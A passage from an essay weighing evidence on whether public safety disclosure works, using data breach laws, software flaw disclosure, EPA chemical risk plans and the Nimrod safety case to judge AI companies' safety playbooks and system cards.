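If the effect is real, it came entirely from putting information that was already public where important readers would see it, in the same format for every company. Anthropic has already told prospective investors something about automated research that readers of its latest system card would not have guessed. AI companies could cheaply inform investors every year by each including a standard table of safety incidents in their annual reports.

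### Data breaches

Between 2005 and 2009, most American states passed laws that require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. These laws could reduce identity theft because people who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close an account, and because companies may improve their security to avoid having to send one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the different dates on which states adopted these laws to estimate their effect. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. The estimate has varied considerably. *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, by Schneier, reports 2% from an early draft with data up to 2007 and 5.7% from a later manuscript by Romanosky and colleagues with data up to 2009.

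The data are also weak because they come from victims who complained to a federal agency, and many victims don't know how the thief got their details. The study therefore had to use the total number of thefts to infer the effect on those caused by breaches. It also couldn't separate the two routes, so some or all of the improvement may have come from customers protecting themselves. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the effectiveness of these laws as far from settled.

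A simpler study that counted breaches before and after each law could be misleading. Romanosky and colleagues explain that reported breaches rise when a law forces companies to report them, even if security is improving. Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem. If OpenAI discloses more cases of misaligned behaviour next year than this year, the increase may mean that its models are getting worse or that its new disclosure procedure is working.

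Investors seem to put only brief pressure on companies that disclose breaches. Earlier research reviewed by Romanosky and colleagues found that a company's shares fell by about 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, but the fall was short-lived. To someone whose bank statements have leaked, prompt notice may matter more than any effect on the share price.

### Software flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can report it only to the company that makes the program (the vendor) or disclose it publicly. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined whether public disclosure makes vendors release repairs (patches) sooner. The 2006 conference version found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

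This effect is large, but the data date from 2001–2003, according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-examined them. Researchers also don't choose at random which flaws to publish immediately, so those flaws may differ from the ones they keep quiet about. Faster patches don't necessarily mean fewer break-ins, because immediate publication tells attackers about the flaw while every user is still exposed.

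The pressure works partly because the public can see whether the vendor has released a patch, and researchers can test the patch against the original flaw. A vendor's response to prompt injection is harder to judge, as OpenAI's repair of its Atlas browser showed.

### Outcomes and plans

Restaurant grades, mine violation records, data breach notices and software flaw disclosures show the public what has gone wrong or what an inspector found. A safety playbook mostly describes what a company plans to do, and the company can ignore even an excellent plan.

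One of the eight laws that Fung and colleagues rated requires something like a safety plan. Since the 1980s, American employers have had to keep a data sheet for each hazardous chemical in the workplace, listing its dangers, the precautions to take and what to do in an emergency. The results were mixed. An evaluation of 150 sheets found only 11% accurate in all four areas checked: health effects, first aid, protective measures and exposure limits. In other studies, workers understood about 60% of the information.

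In one survey, 30% of employers had switched to less hazardous chemicals in response to safety data sheets. Fung and colleagues concluded that the sheets worked better for corporate buyers of chemicals than for the workers they were meant to protect. System cards may follow the same pattern. The user of an email assistant will probably never read the card for the model behind it, but the deployer's engineers might, and they can choose a different model.

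### Chemical plants and their worst cases

The closest match to a safety playbook is the risk management plan that American chemical plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress ordered these plans in 1990, six years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and the first were due in 1999. They apply to any site, including water treatment works and fertiliser depots, that holds more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable substances.

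Each plan contains a worst-case scenario, in which the plant's largest container of a substance fails. The company works out how far the harm could spread and how many people live within that distance. The plan also describes more likely accidents, those the plant has had over the past five years, its prevention programme and its emergency arrangements. The company must update the plan at least every five years.

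The EPA sets the assumptions that companies must use for the worst case. For a toxic gas, they must generally assume that the whole quantity escapes within ten minutes. They may count a passive safeguard, such as a wall around the tank, but not one that needs power or a person to operate it. AI companies could use a similar rule. The maker of the email assistant would then have to assume in its worst case that the user approves every draft, rather than rely on an optimistic estimate of how carefully people read a confirmation screen.

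The EPA originally intended to put the plans online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use the worst-case scenarios to find the plants where an attack would kill the most people. In 1999 Congress restricted access to the scenarios. Under the rules that followed, people could read them in federal reading rooms, for a limited number of plants each month, and could take notes but not make copies. After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA took the rest of the plans off its website.

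The fear was reasonable, but the restriction most affected the people living near the plants. A family near a chlorine tank needs to know how far the gas could travel, and few families will visit a government reading room to find out. The restriction also made it hard to compare plants. The maker of the email assistant has an easier choice, because it can withhold its filter settings and still tell customers about the danger.

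Some evidence suggests that accidents have become rarer. The EPA counted more than 1,500 reportable accidents at these plants in the ten years to 2013, or about 150 a year, and 488 from 2016 to 2020, or just under 100 a year. But these figures can't isolate the effect of publication, because the same rules required prevention programmes and exposed plants to inspections and fines. There is also no comparison group like the mines whose owners didn't have to follow the disclosure rule, and both the number of plants covered and the way they work have changed.

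Some plants did remove the danger altogether. In *Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006), the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, identified 284 sites that had switched to safer chemicals or processes since 1999. Some water works replaced chlorine gas with liquid bleach. Managers' reasons for switching included security and the safety of workers and neighbours. However, the survey can't establish how many sites would have switched if they hadn't been required to write down a worst-case scenario.

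A plan can also follow the rules but leave out the danger. In April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. The depot had filed a risk management plan for its ammonia, which gave a gas leak as the worst case and didn't mention any danger of fire or explosion. The substance that exploded was ammonium nitrate, which wasn't on the EPA's list of chemicals requiring a plan. Most AI developers' frameworks similarly don't cover an ordinary leak of bank statements.

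### The Nimrod safety case

Some industries rely on safety cases, the kind of structured argument that Anthropic uses in its risk reports. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe.

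BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had finished a safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for about 30 years, and that proving this had become a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented its work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The team had considered a fire in the part of the aircraft where this one probably began, but judged it improbable. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

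Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and saved the crew. A poor one was worse than none, because it gave everyone a reason to stop looking for dangers. He wanted future safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by people who work with the aircraft.

This safety case was not public, so its failure isn't evidence against publishing safety cases. But publication alone might not have helped much. A reader could have noticed the hazards left open, but somebody had to look inside the aircraft to see how close the fuel could come to the pipe. Reviewers of an AI product would likewise need access to the logs and permission to run their own attacks, as well as the company's argument.

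Anthropic partly avoids the Nimrod team's first mistake in its August risk report by admitting that its argument might be wrong, but the report is long. QinetiQ's role is also a warning to AI companies' reviewers, because an independent adviser adds nothing by approving a document without testing it.

### How AI playbooks compare

Disclosure worked best where four conditions held, and AI playbooks meet them only in part.

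| Condition | Examples from other industries | AI playbooks |
|---|---|---|
| A simple measure | A letter grade, a count of violations, a patch that exists or doesn't | Occasionally, such as the share of prompt injections that succeed |
| Comparable firms | Inspectors apply the same checklist to every restaurant | Rarely, since companies choose their own tests and thresholds |
| Readers who can act | Diners walk on, investors sell, regulators delay a merger | Partly, since businesses can change supplier but people mentioned in a user's emails cannot |
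| Inspection | County and federal inspectors visit and record what they find | Limited, with voluntary reviews, new powers in the EU and audits in Illinois from 2028 |

Inspection is probably the most important of these for AI. Inspectors graded Los Angeles restaurants, and mine owners copied their violations from a government database. AI companies, by contrast, usually design and run their own tests and decide which results to publish. A simple measure that nobody outside the company has checked could make matters worse, because readers would trust it more than a vague paragraph.

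Disclosure can also lead people to improve the published numbers without improving safety. Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania operated on more healthy patients after the states began publishing death rates, according to research cited by Fung and colleagues. Some manufacturers replaced the toxic chemicals they had to report with unlisted ones that may have been more dangerous. If regulators ranked email assistants by the number of leaks users report, a company could improve its ranking by hiding the report button. To detect this, an inspector would need to compare user reports with the company's logs.

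The evidence on publishing safety outcomes is mixed, but some of the studies have comparison groups, and the mine study found fewer injuries. The evidence on publishing plans is much weaker, because the chemical accident figures have no comparison group and the Nimrod Review investigated a single failure. It would therefore be unwise to expect an AI company to become safer merely because it has published a good plan.

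A plan is still useful as a standard for judging outcomes, especially if the company publishes the plan and the outcomes together. The maker of the email assistant promises to stop sending within two and a half hours of the fifth report. Beside that promise, it could state how many times it had to stop sending in the past year, how long each response took and who outside the company checked the times.
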